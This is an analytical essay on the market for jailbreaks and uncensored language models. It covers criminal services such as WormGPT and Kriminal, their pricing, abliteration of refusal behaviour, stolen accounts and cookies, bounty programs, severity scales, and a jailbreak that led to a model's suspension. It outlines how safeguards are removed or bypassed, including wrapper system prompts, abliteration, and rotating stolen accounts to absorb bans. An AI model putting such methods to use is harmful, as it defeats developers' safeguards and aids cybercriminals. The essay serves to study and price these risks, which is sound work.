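*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, shows how easily a seller or customer can use an uncensored model instead of a jailbreak. The researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, by starting with 1,218 known uncensored models and using relationships between models, such as which was derived from which, to identify others. They found 11,598, and all 84 that they tested at random were uncensored.

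That total overstates the number of distinct models, because about three-quarters are compressed copies of others. It also includes general-purpose models whose makers never gave them safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is a base version of Mistral-7B, which Positive Technologies later found inside WormGPT. Most people who downloaded it presumably had ordinary uses in mind.

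Removing a model's safeguards takes little work. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and deletes it without retraining the model. In tests, the original models answered about 13% of a set of harmful requests, and the abliterated versions answered 68%. Unlike a jailbreak, this change is permanent, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

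Lin and colleagues then searched three criminal forums for 1,124 terms taken from these models' names. They collected 16,106 listings, narrowed them with the keywords from the earlier study, and read the rest, of which only 32 were relevant. Twenty promoted applications, and the other 12 gave free instructions for building a substitute for services such as WormGPT. One user posted a script for a homemade version of DarkGPT and explained which free models to run it on.

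The low counts in both studies reflect the search method more than the size of the trade. Many model names are ordinary words, such as Dolphin or Capybara, so searching for them returns many irrelevant posts. Searching by name also misses the many sellers who hide which model their service uses. The 12 free guides matter more than the totals because they limit what sellers can charge anyone who can follow instructions.

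Much of the demand for uncensored models is for erotic role-play rather than hacking. The researchers found 52 web applications running on these models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and only ten offered hacking help or malicious code. Muah.AI, one of the role-play services, charges $19.99 to $99.99 a month and claims over 14,000 active users on its chat server. The researchers found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying, which they treat as a minimum count of paying users.

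### Prices since 2025

By 2025 sellers were using the name WormGPT for almost anything. The Record reports that services sold as WormGPT, FraudGPT or EvilGPT usually cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and that some sellers charge €5,000 for a private installation.

In September 2025 a service called WormGPT 4 began advertising at $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could not learn whether it used a tuned model or a persistent jailbreak. A year costs as much as three and a half months at the monthly rate, and lifetime access costs only $45 more than a year. A seller who expected customers to stay for several years would probably charge more for lifetime access. Discounting it to get money up front makes sense if the service may soon be gone.

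The cheapest paid service of 2026 was MessiahGPT. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) credits its discovery to the security company Trellix, which describes the trade in *Weaponized AI* (2026). According to Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers, the operators offered 50 free queries without registration and subscriptions from $8 a month in cryptocurrency. Cyber Security News reports that Trellix confirmed the service was live but could not verify the operators' claim that they had built their own model from scratch. Training a new model costs far more than a few $8 subscriptions would bring in, so they seem more likely to have used a free model or a wrapper.

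| Service | What runs it | Advertised price | Does it need a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | Tuned free model, according to its seller | €109 a month | No, if the seller was truthful |
| WormGPT 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | $50 a month, $175 a year, $220 for life | Unknown |
| KawaiiGPT (2025) | Undisclosed | Free | Unknown |
| Xanthorox | Own models, according to its creator | $300 a month | No, if the creator is truthful |
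| Luciferus (2026) | Uncensored model, possibly Qwen | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47 on its website | No |
| MessiahGPT (2026) | Own model, according to its operators | From $8 a month | Unknown |
| Kriminal (2026) | Grok, through a reseller | Free tier, then $12.99 to $99 a month | Yes, a system prompt |

Most of these prices fit the ranges given by Oleg Skulkin, who runs threat intelligence at the Russian security company BI.ZONE. He told Vedomosti that standard subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month and premium ones $200 to $350, with the most expensive reaching $1,000. He said the customers are mainly beginners, who pay so they don't have to bypass a model's safeguards themselves or run a model on their own computers.

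This makes the trade look more like selling convenience than selling scarce techniques. Kriminal charges roughly ten cents a message for answers that a patient user might get directly from Grok. KawaiiGPT is free, and Unit 42 installed it in under five minutes. Its maker claimed over 500 registered users, with several hundred active each week. Customers still pay for the other services because they don't know about the free ones or don't want to bother with them. Some pay because a large model needs more computing power than most people own.

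The tools that buyers get have limits. CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* reports that, according to Andy Piazza of Unit 42, antivirus tools easily detect most of the malware that AI models wrote in his company's tests. He was more worried that a beginner can now ask for an attack tool without knowing the technical terms.

### Sellers of jailbreaks themselves

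A smaller group of sellers offers only the jailbreak, not a chatbot. Customers rent a set of templates that should work on their own accounts for ChatGPT or another commercial model. Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums, calls these products jailbreak frameworks and says they cost $50 to $200 a month. It found one called BRUTUS on the Exploit forum, with reusable templates for several leading models, but does not give a separate price for it.

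BRUTUS's seller has more use for fresh jailbreaks than almost anyone else in this market, because his monthly subscribers expect the templates to keep working. Group-IB describes a template that went on sale on Exploit in October. By December, defenders had added it to public sets of detection rules, and a few weeks later the seller released a second version with new methods. A template that lasts two or three months needs replacing four to six times a year. The seller could find the replacements himself, copy them from public forums or buy them from someone like Dana. Group-IB doesn't say which he does.

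In the first nine months of 2025, Group-IB counted 251 posts that offered jailbreaks for sale or asked for them, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Because the total combines offers and requests, we can't tell from it whether a finder like Dana would have more customers or more competitors. It averages only about one post a day across all the forums that Group-IB watches, and one seller who reposts an advertisement every week could account for 39 of them.

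Those 251 posts also compete with free advice. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that forum members who call themselves experienced AI users share prompt templates and lessons from their own experiments.

### Stolen accounts

A criminal can also buy access to a commercial model that someone else is paying for. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the trade by another security company, reports that free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market. Sellers offer hijacked accounts and API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Forum members also trade instructions for abusing student discounts, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026).

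Some buyers prefer session cookies, the files that keep a user signed in. Anyone who has the cookie can continue the session without a password or a second login step. Paubox reports that one member of a Russian-language forum was buying Claude cookies in bulk, and that a service called CheapAI sold discounted access to commercial models. Paubox gives no prices for either.

The buyer of a stolen account still needs a jailbreak to get answers that the model refuses to give the account's real owner, though he can ask for a translation or a harmless-looking piece of code without one. If the developer's classifiers flag his attempts, the developer bans the real owner's account, and the buyer can switch to another stolen account. Cheap stolen accounts thus make unreliable jailbreaks more useful, because even when a technique fails nine times out of ten, the user loses little besides access to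 other people's subscriptions.

Stolen subscriptions to leading AI models also give criminals less reason to pay a seller of unrestricted access. Much of the work in cybercrime, such as translating messages or sorting through stolen documents, involves requests that look ordinary on their own. Rapid7 concludes that criminals mainly use AI to speed up such routine tasks. For those tasks, a stolen subscription may be more useful than an uncensored model that gives poor answers.

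### Advertisements and customers

Nearly all the recent evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe. Group-IB's page on jailbreaks ends with an offer to test the reader's AI systems, and Unit 42's report includes an advertisement for its own AI security assessment. These companies benefit when readers are alarmed, and some of their statistics are alarming but not very informative. For example, Group-IB reports that forum posts containing the word "AI" rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so posts about AI probably rose on other kinds of forums as well.

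However, some of the same companies have published findings that make the trade look less impressive. ThreatDown found that Kriminal was a wrapper, and Positive Technologies found that one WormGPT was a small free model with invented features. Rapid7 calls many of the smaller brands disposable marketing shells and says its price examples are only indicative. It does not count services or customers, so its survey is more useful for learning what kinds of product are on sale than how many people buy them.

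Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the subject, but they still mostly count what people write. The criminologist Benoît Dupont and his colleagues read 163 threads about AI from 21 forums, covering January to July 2025. Fifty threads were about criminal AI products, and WormGPT accounted for 26% of the product mentions. Many forum members complained about quality or worried that the services were logging what they typed. Dupont told Help Net Security that advertising for these products does not mean people are adopting them.

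Few figures for paying customers are available, and they are small. The WormGPT that Positive Technologies examined had more than 4,000 registered accounts, of which about 200 had a paid subscription. If those 200 customers paid the $20 to $50 a month that Skulkin considers standard, the operator took in $4,000 to $10,000 a month. That is close to the corrected estimate for the original WormGPT three years earlier. Group-IB says that at least three sellers, charging $30 to $200 a month, had more than 1,000 users between them. If one user in twenty pays, as with the WormGPT that Positive Technologies examined, 1,000 users would mean 50 customers. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers when Unit 42 looked, but that count may include researchers such as Unit 42.

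These numbers cover only sellers that researchers found, and an operator with a few rich clients would have good reasons not to advertise. Rapid7 says professional-grade systems can cost thousands of dollars. Buyers at that level pay for a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits, so the high price is not necessarily the price of a jailbreak.

### What the finder gets

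None of these researchers or companies records what sellers paid people who found jailbreaks. Their figures are all prices that end users pay for access or, in the case of the frameworks, for templates. Cato found some evidence that criminals were recruiting AI specialists to build custom uncensored models, which would reduce the need for jailbreaks.

The sellers that researchers have examined closely had cheaper options than buying a jailbreak. EscapeGPT's prompt resembled a public one, Kriminal's operators wrote a system prompt, and Luciferus probably runs on a free model. Jailbreaks could still be sold privately without a public price, and the requests Group-IB counted show that some people want to buy them.

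The sellers also want different jailbreaks from the ones developers pay for. All 14 services in the 2023 study advertised malicious code, and ten advertised phishing emails. None specifically advertised help with biological weapons, although six claimed to answer anything. If Dana's jailbreak works for malware but not for biology, it earns her no bounty, and the sellers who could use it have not published what they would pay. She would have to prove that it works, without revealing it, to an anonymous seller on a forum who might have taken other customers' money and sent them nothing.

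## What one working jailbreak is worth to a buyer, and to the developer

Sellers of unrestricted AI access don't publish what they pay for jailbreaks, if they pay at all. But a simple formula gives the most that a seller could sensibly offer:

highest price = monthly profit × share of sales that depend on the jailbreak ÷ monthly chance that it stops working

Profit times share is the money the seller would lose each month without the jailbreak. Dividing that by the monthly chance that the jailbreak fails gives the expected total over its life. If the chance is 1/2, the seller gets one month of sales, then has a 1/2 chance of a second month, a 1/4 chance of a third, and so on. These add up to an expected two months, or 1 divided by 1/2.

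The best-known profit figure is the $28,325 that Lin and colleagues attributed to WormGPT over just under two months in 2023, or roughly $14,000 a month. Suppose a similar seller would lose half its customers if its jailbreak failed, and the jailbreak has a one-half chance of failing each month. Then $7,000 of monthly profit depends on a jailbreak that lasts two months on average, so the jailbreak is worth about $7,000 × 2, or $14,000.

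All three inputs are assumptions, and the $14,000 a month is too high. It is revenue, from which the seller still has to pay for computing, hosting and advertising. It also comes from a total that seems to overstate the payments, and the corrected figure of about $5,600 a month lowers the jailbreak's value to $5,600. WormGPT's seller claimed to run a tuned model that needed no jailbreak, so its revenue shows only how large such a business can be. The formula also assumes that the jailbreak earns a full first month's profit. If it can stop working during that month, its expected life in the example drops from two months to one, and its value halves.

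| Case | Monthly profit | Share that depends on the jailbreak | Monthly chance of failure | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT's published revenue | $14,000 | 50% | 50% | $14,000 |
| Corrected revenue | $5,600 | 50% | 50% | $5,600 |
| Corrected revenue, good free substitute | $5,600 | 10% | 50% | $1,120 |
| Published revenue, longer-lasting jailbreak | $14,000 | 50% | 10% | $70,000 |

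A seller who paid the full $14,000 would gain nothing from the deal, so he would offer Dana less. If they split the value evenly, she gets $7,000. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that he will pay, his offer is worth $3,500 to her, the same as Anthropic's $35,000 bounty at the 10% odds in the earlier example. The numbers are invented, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows how a small criminal business could compete with a much larger advertised reward when the finder doubts she will receive it.

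### What lowers the price

An uncensored model reduces the share of sales that depend on a jailbreak. If a seller can switch to one and keep nine out of ten customers, only a tenth of his profit depends on the jailbreak, as in the third row of the table. For phishing emails and simple code, the share may be even smaller.

The cost of finding another jailbreak also limits what a buyer will pay. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked in every subject tested and $24 for one that worked for cyberattacks alone. Some of the ingredients came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. A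 buyer whose own service runs on Grok therefore has little reason to pay much more than $58 plus the sales he would lose while looking for a replacement himself.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. A seller of WormGPT's size would probably lose money on the search, even using the inflated revenue figure. FAR.AI warns that its numbers measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. The estimates are also for a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who refined the attacks that worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so a skilled finder might spend much less than $14,000.

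Copying lowers a jailbreak's value because a rival with the same prompt can undercut the seller. Hiding the prompt from customers offers little protection. Most of the free malicious chatbots that Lin and colleagues found displayed their jailbreak prompts openly, and the researchers extracted or reconstructed the prompts behind 54 of the 55 that didn't. A seller who runs a wrapper also sends the prompt to the developer's servers with every request, so he can't earn money from it without giving the developer a chance to notice it.

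Dana also can't let a buyer inspect her jailbreak before he pays, because once he has read the prompt he no longer needs to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information in 1962. She could instead ask him for a few forbidden requests and send back the model's answers. But an uncensored model could have written those answers, and even a genuine demonstration doesn't tell him how long the jailbreak will last or how many other people already have it. A cautious buyer will offer less because of these doubts, and an honest finder has no easy way to resolve them.

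### What raises it

Dana can sell the same prompt more than once. Suppose three sellers with separate groups of customers each buy it, and each seller's use has an independent 50% chance per month of leading the developer to fix it. The chance that the prompt stops working in a given month rises to 87.5%, which lowers the most each seller would pay from $14,000 to $8,000. Dana could still collect up to $24,000. She could collect more by telling each buyer that he was the only one, but buyers who expect this will offer less from the start.

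The bigger increase comes from capabilities that no free model has. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted it to about 40 organizations. On one standardized test, Mythos produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a software flaw), while Anthropic's previous leading model had produced two in several hundred attempts, according to Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026). An uncensored model is no substitute for a buyer who needs that level of skill, so nearly all his profit would depend on the jailbreak. The same article cites an estimate that other models with equivalent skills would be widely available within 6 to 24 months of the announcement, so the premium on any one model's hacking skills is temporary even if nobody fixes the jailbreak.

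A buyer like this might use the jailbreak for his own attacks instead of selling subscriptions. Suppose a ransomware gang thinks a jailbroken frontier model gives it a 10% chance of one extra $500,000 ransom before the jailbreak fails. The gang could pay up to $50,000, as much as OpenAI's highest jailbreak bounty. These figures are also invented, but the jailbreak's value here depends on the ransom, which can be far larger than what a $20 subscription service earns.

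Most of the attackers Anthropic has studied wanted something simpler. The company examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 67.3% had used Claude to help write malware, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (moving deeper into a network after breaking in). Demand for harder tasks may be growing, though. Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second, and their use of AI shifted from phishing toward work inside networks they had already entered. The sample covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and had enough information to assess, so it may miss the most careful attackers, who are also the most likely to pay well.

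### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers need to judge a jailbreak's value too, if only to decide which reports to deal with first. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a provisional level.

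| Axis | What earns a high score | Likely effect on a buyer's price |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Raises it |
| Breadth of capability gain | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Raises it, because more customers can use it |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or prompting skill needed to mount an attack | Raises it, because the service costs less to run |
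| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Lowers it, because buyers can get it for free |

Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The pricing formula accounts for this through the share of sales that depend on the jailbreak, because customers will pay extra only for what they can't get elsewhere. If a free model can do everything the jailbroken one can, the jailbreak adds nothing to what the seller earns, and the formula gives a price of zero. Anthropic's raters would give it zero for capability gain, stop there and classify it as CJS-0.

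A jailbreak that produces unreliable answers is worth less to both the buyer and the developer. If only two of a jailbroken model's ten answers work, an attacker needs expertise to tell which two. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score for that reason, and a beginner would pay less for such a service.

However, the two measures can differ when customers are badly informed. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the available tools, whether or not a given attacker knows about them. Kriminal's subscribers pay mostly for convenience, so a jailbreak can earn money even if its capability gain is zero.

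Ease of weaponization also matters commercially. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* describes it as whether someone can turn the technique into a framework, an application or an API. Operators of jailbreak-as-a-service sites have to do this because their customers won't prompt the model through twenty messages themselves.

Discoverability raises a jailbreak's severity score but lowers its price. A technique that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, yet a finder could charge the most for it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks. Such a prompt would be an emergency for the developer, but nobody would need to buy it. Developers therefore shouldn't set bounties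 by severity score, because a finder could then earn more by reporting a trick already circulating on a forum than by reporting one that only she knows.

Anthropic can raise a jailbreak above its calculated level but cannot lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no quick fix, for example because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model. A buyer would also pay more for such a jailbreak because it is less likely to stop working soon.

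0DIN, the independent bounty operator, rates jailbreaks differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of AI companies affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how many subjects the technique works on, and 30% on the quality of the answers. In its worked example, a technique that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't account for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak, so one that produces textbook material can score as high as one that produces new attacks. But it does count how many companies a technique affects, which Anthropic's four axes leave out. A wrapper's operator would value a technique that works on several companies' models, because the operator could switch to another company when one of them fixes it.

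The Frontier Model Forum's later draft keeps Anthropic's emphasis on capability gain. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it leaves the model about as capable of cyberattacks as a version without safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

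### Whether both sides want the same jailbreaks

A price comparison means little if developers and gray-market sellers are buying different things, and mostly they are.

| Output | What developers offer for a jailbreak | What gray-market services advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons information | Up to $35,000 (Anthropic) or $50,000 (OpenAI) if universal | None of the 14 services in the 2023 study named it |
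| Malware and hacking | Anthropic invites reports on Fable 5 but advertises no payment | All 14 services |
| Phishing emails | No advertised payment, though Anthropic's cyber program covers phishing that delivers malware | Ten of the 14 services |
| Fraud and scams without malware | Outside Anthropic's cyber classifiers | Common, including scam websites |
| Erotic role-play | Nothing | 37 of 52 web applications built on uncensored models |

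The difference is just as clear when the free chatbots are included. Of the 212 services and chatbots that Lin and colleagues examined, 93% offered malicious code, 42% phishing emails and 17% scam websites. The researchers searched with keywords related to cybercrime tools, so they would probably have missed a specialist seller of biological information. But a general service that had a working biology jailbreak and saw demand for it would have had little reason not to advertise it.

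The large bounties therefore don't cover the main areas where sellers compete for customers. If Dana's jailbreak works only for biology, she can apply for a bounty, but the known sellers have no obvious use for it. The other buyers would be people who want the weapon or the knowledge itself. The pricing formula can't estimate what they would pay, because they aren't trying to make a monthly profit.

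A truly universal jailbreak could be worth something to both buyers and developers. FAR.AI's $58 attack on Grok worked for biological, chemical and cyber requests, so one jailbreak can cover several subjects, at least on a weakly defended model. But SpaceXAI doesn't pay for jailbreaks of Grok. The developers that do pay use separate classifiers for separate subjects, so a prompt that gets past the biology classifier may still fail against the malware classifier, and vice versa. The developers that offer the most money have therefore made it harder for one jailbreak to satisfy both markets.

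Anthropic's first offer, in August 2024, overlapped more with gray-market demand because it covered cybersecurity as well as weapons. When the company narrowed the program, it stopped paying for the jailbreaks that criminals most often want.

### Governments and exploit brokers

Intelligence agencies might value a jailbreak of a leading model more than any criminal seller would, but the evidence on this trade includes no documented purchase by a government or an exploit broker. The surveys by Group-IB, Rapid7 and Lin and colleagues cover forum sellers and their subscribers. Agencies are unlikely to advertise on those forums, so their absence is weak evidence that they don't buy jailbreaks.

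An American agency may not need a jailbreak, because in late June 2026 the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign agencies have a stronger motive, but they would first have to get an account, and Anthropic tries to keep its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. They could also search for a jailbreak themselves, which would be a small expense for a national intelligence service even at ten times FAR.AI's $14,000. An agency might still buy one to save time or to hide its involvement.

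A jailbreak is also risky for a broker to hold, because the developer can fix it for every user of its servers at once, whereas a software flaw can remain useful on devices that haven't been updated. If a broker spends two months finding a government customer, the jailbreak might no longer work by the time of the sale.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

What a developer loses from a jailbreak can be very different from what an attacker gains. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both run on the same underlying model, so without Fable 5's safeguards, ordinary customers would have access to Mythos-level hacking skills.

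Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the matter with US officials.

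Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the following day from unnamed sources on both sides. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take down both models, citing a national security threat it did not describe. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

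The order barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's employees, from using the models, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak had helped Amazon's researchers. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin and none of the skills unique to Mythos. On the severity scale Anthropic published soon afterward, those results would mean a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0.

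Anthropic designed the scale and had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report."

Officials seem to have been worried about more than this one technique. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a harmless bypass of Fable 5 was alarming because the next one might reach dangerous capabilities that weaker models lack. That concern is reasonable, but Amazon's findings were weak evidence for it. The safety margin exists so that small failures like this one don't expose anything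 dangerous. Showing that the dangerous capabilities were within reach would have required getting the model to do something weaker models couldn't.

The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, one safety filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report ended the 18-day standoff. The Commerce Department's AI testing center reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

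### What the suspension cost, and whether a bounty could have prevented it

Anthropic's account doesn't include an estimate of its losses. Suppose that not having Fable 5 on sale reduced its revenue by $1 million a day, after counting what customers spent on older Claude models instead. Eighteen days without it would then have cost Anthropic $18 million, 360 times OpenAI's $50,000 bounty. The jailbreak that caused this loss would have been worth almost nothing to a criminal, who could have gotten the same results from Haiku.

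Other costs may have been larger than the lost sales. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company had recently filed for a public share offering. Bove says the risk of another shutdown by the government could interfere with the offering. A 0.1% fall in the valuation would have been $965 million, though he doesn't report that it fell. Customers also learned that a model could disappear overnight. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to consider open models they can own, or to avoid the newest models altogether.

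With so much at stake, Anthropic could easily afford to pay more than the $14,000 a month that one seller earns. But a higher bounty would not necessarily have prevented the order. If Amazon did go to Anthropic first, Anthropic already had the report that a bounty is meant to obtain. Amazon was not choosing between a $35,000 reward and a criminal buyer, and a HackerOne bounty could not have stopped it from talking to the White House, which it did without an NDA. The technique also wouldn't have qualified for the paid program, because it was narrow and concerned software, while Anthropic was paying for universal biology jailbreaks.

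A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. If that is true, a faster response might have helped more than a larger reward. An agreed severity scale might also have helped, by giving officials and the company a common way to discuss what the jailbreak could do. But officials worried about the next jailbreak could have accepted a CJS-0 rating for this one and still issued the order.

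A bounty could have made a difference if it had led someone to find and report the technique before the release on 9 June. The value of such a report to Anthropic is the potential loss multiplied by how much the report reduces the chance of that loss. If one report lowered the chance of an $18 million suspension by one percentage point, it would be worth $180,000, several times the highest bounty on offer.

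Nobody knows in advance which report that will be. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models. If there were 1,000 of them and one would lead to an $18 million suspension, the average jailbreak would cost the company $18,000. Paying $35,000 for each would come to $35 million, almost twice the loss from the suspension, and every fix could block more legitimate work. Universal jailbreaks are rarer and more dangerous, so a developer can afford to pay much more for each one. That is a good reason to reserve large bounties for them, but doing so leaves narrow jailbreaks like Amazon's outside the paid program, even when they end up costing the developer a lot.

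## Why people look for jailbreaks, and what they do with them

Many people who look for jailbreaks want something besides money, so prices alone don't predict what they will do with the ones they find. Some enjoy the puzzle, some want credit for solving it, and some want to show the public that AI companies have less control over their models than they claim. A bounty offers these people cash, but the secrecy it requires can keep them from getting credit or showing the public what they found. The most detailed evidence on motives comes from surveys of people who hunt for software flaws in return for bounties.

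### Software bug hunters

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what attracted them to bounties or put them off, and reduced the answers to 54 factors. They then had 159 hunters rate each factor, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons. They probably recruited most of the 159 by directly messaging 586 people who had a public bug report on HackerOne or its competitor Bugcrowd from the first half of 2020.

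The researchers didn't average the ratings, because the step from "very important" to "extremely important" may not be the same size as the step below it. They looked only at which of two factors each hunter rated higher, and used these comparisons to calculate a "worth" for every factor. In their model, the chance that a hunter considers factor A more important than factor B is:

worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

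Money has a worth of 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter has a 53% chance of ranking money above learning. The last column of the table uses the same formula for the other benefits.

| Benefit of bug hunting | Worth | Chance that a hunter puts money ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Legal safe harbor | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
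| Career contacts | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Helping others | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| T-shirts and other gifts | 0.013 | 94% |

Money is hunters' main motive, but only by a small margin. Most don't make a living from bounties. Of the 115 hunters with reported incomes, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year from bounties, including 33 who earned less than $1,000. Eight of the 24 interviewees said other things mattered more than money. One looked for programs that pay nothing because he found bugs more easily there.

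Reputation ranked second to last, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had suggested it might matter as much as money. If anything, their sample should have favored reputation, since most of the hunters had a public bug report to their name. But people may be reluctant to admit that they want to be admired. Reputation also helps hunters get other things on the list, because those with a good record receive more invitations to private programs and companies take their reports more seriously.

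Legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against hunters who follow its rules. Sixteen interviewees called programs without it risky, and six wouldn't consider joining one. Criminal buyers can't offer this protection, so a finder who worries about the law may choose a developer's bounty that includes it over a somewhat higher gray-market price.

Hunters rated restrictions on publishing near the bottom of the work's difficulties, with a worth of 0.041, but 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from bug reports that other hunters had published. Akgul and colleagues conclude that hunters can put up with one secretive program as long as the others publish. Jailbreak hunters don't have those other programs to turn to, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require a non-disclosure agreement for their biology programs. A newcomer like Dana can't study the winning entries,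 so she loses much of the learning that bug hunters value almost as highly as money.

Slow or missing replies were the biggest difficulty, with a worth of 0.130, followed by unexpected decisions on reports, such as a lower reward than the hunter expected. Five interviewees suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. Two said they might not report a flaw if they expected an argument about whether the program covered it. One said that exploiting bugs himself becomes more attractive when a program frustrates him, though he didn't say he had done it. This is only one person's comment, but it shows how a company could lose a finder to the gray market even if prices didn't change.

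All the hunters surveyed already take part in bounty programs. People who sell only to criminals or exploit brokers probably didn't answer, so the survey is better evidence of what keeps hunters in these programs than of what would attract others. HackerOne and Bugcrowd also publish surveys of their users, but Akgul and colleagues regard these as marketing that nobody has independently verified.

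### Why people attack chatbots

Attacking chatbots became a popular pastime within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who did it, in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers at Microsoft and Google, an artist, several students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

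Most of them did it in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another tried to get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax, but got a story in which the two hugged and discussed their feelings, which he liked better. Some treated jailbreaking as a game with a set goal, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead, and one challenged his friends and family to play.

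Many also worried about what AI might do. One participant wanted people to stop believing that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had powerful AI under control. In his view, "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately." A developer could hardly pay him to keep quiet, because he looked for jailbreaks in order to tell the public.

When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many participants mentioned credit from other enthusiasts or attention on social media. One had written a post that 100,000 people saw. Participants also mentioned money. A few already attacked models as part of their jobs, and one said he was doing it to get hired.

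These interviews are weak evidence that jailbreakers don't care about bounties. They took place 19 months before Anthropic first offered money for universal jailbreaks, so participants had little chance to show interest in such bounties. Inie and colleagues also chose people who shared their work openly, defined the activity they studied as non-malicious, and acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about crimes. They deliberately didn't count how many people held each motive, so we can't rank recognition against money as we can for software bug hunters.

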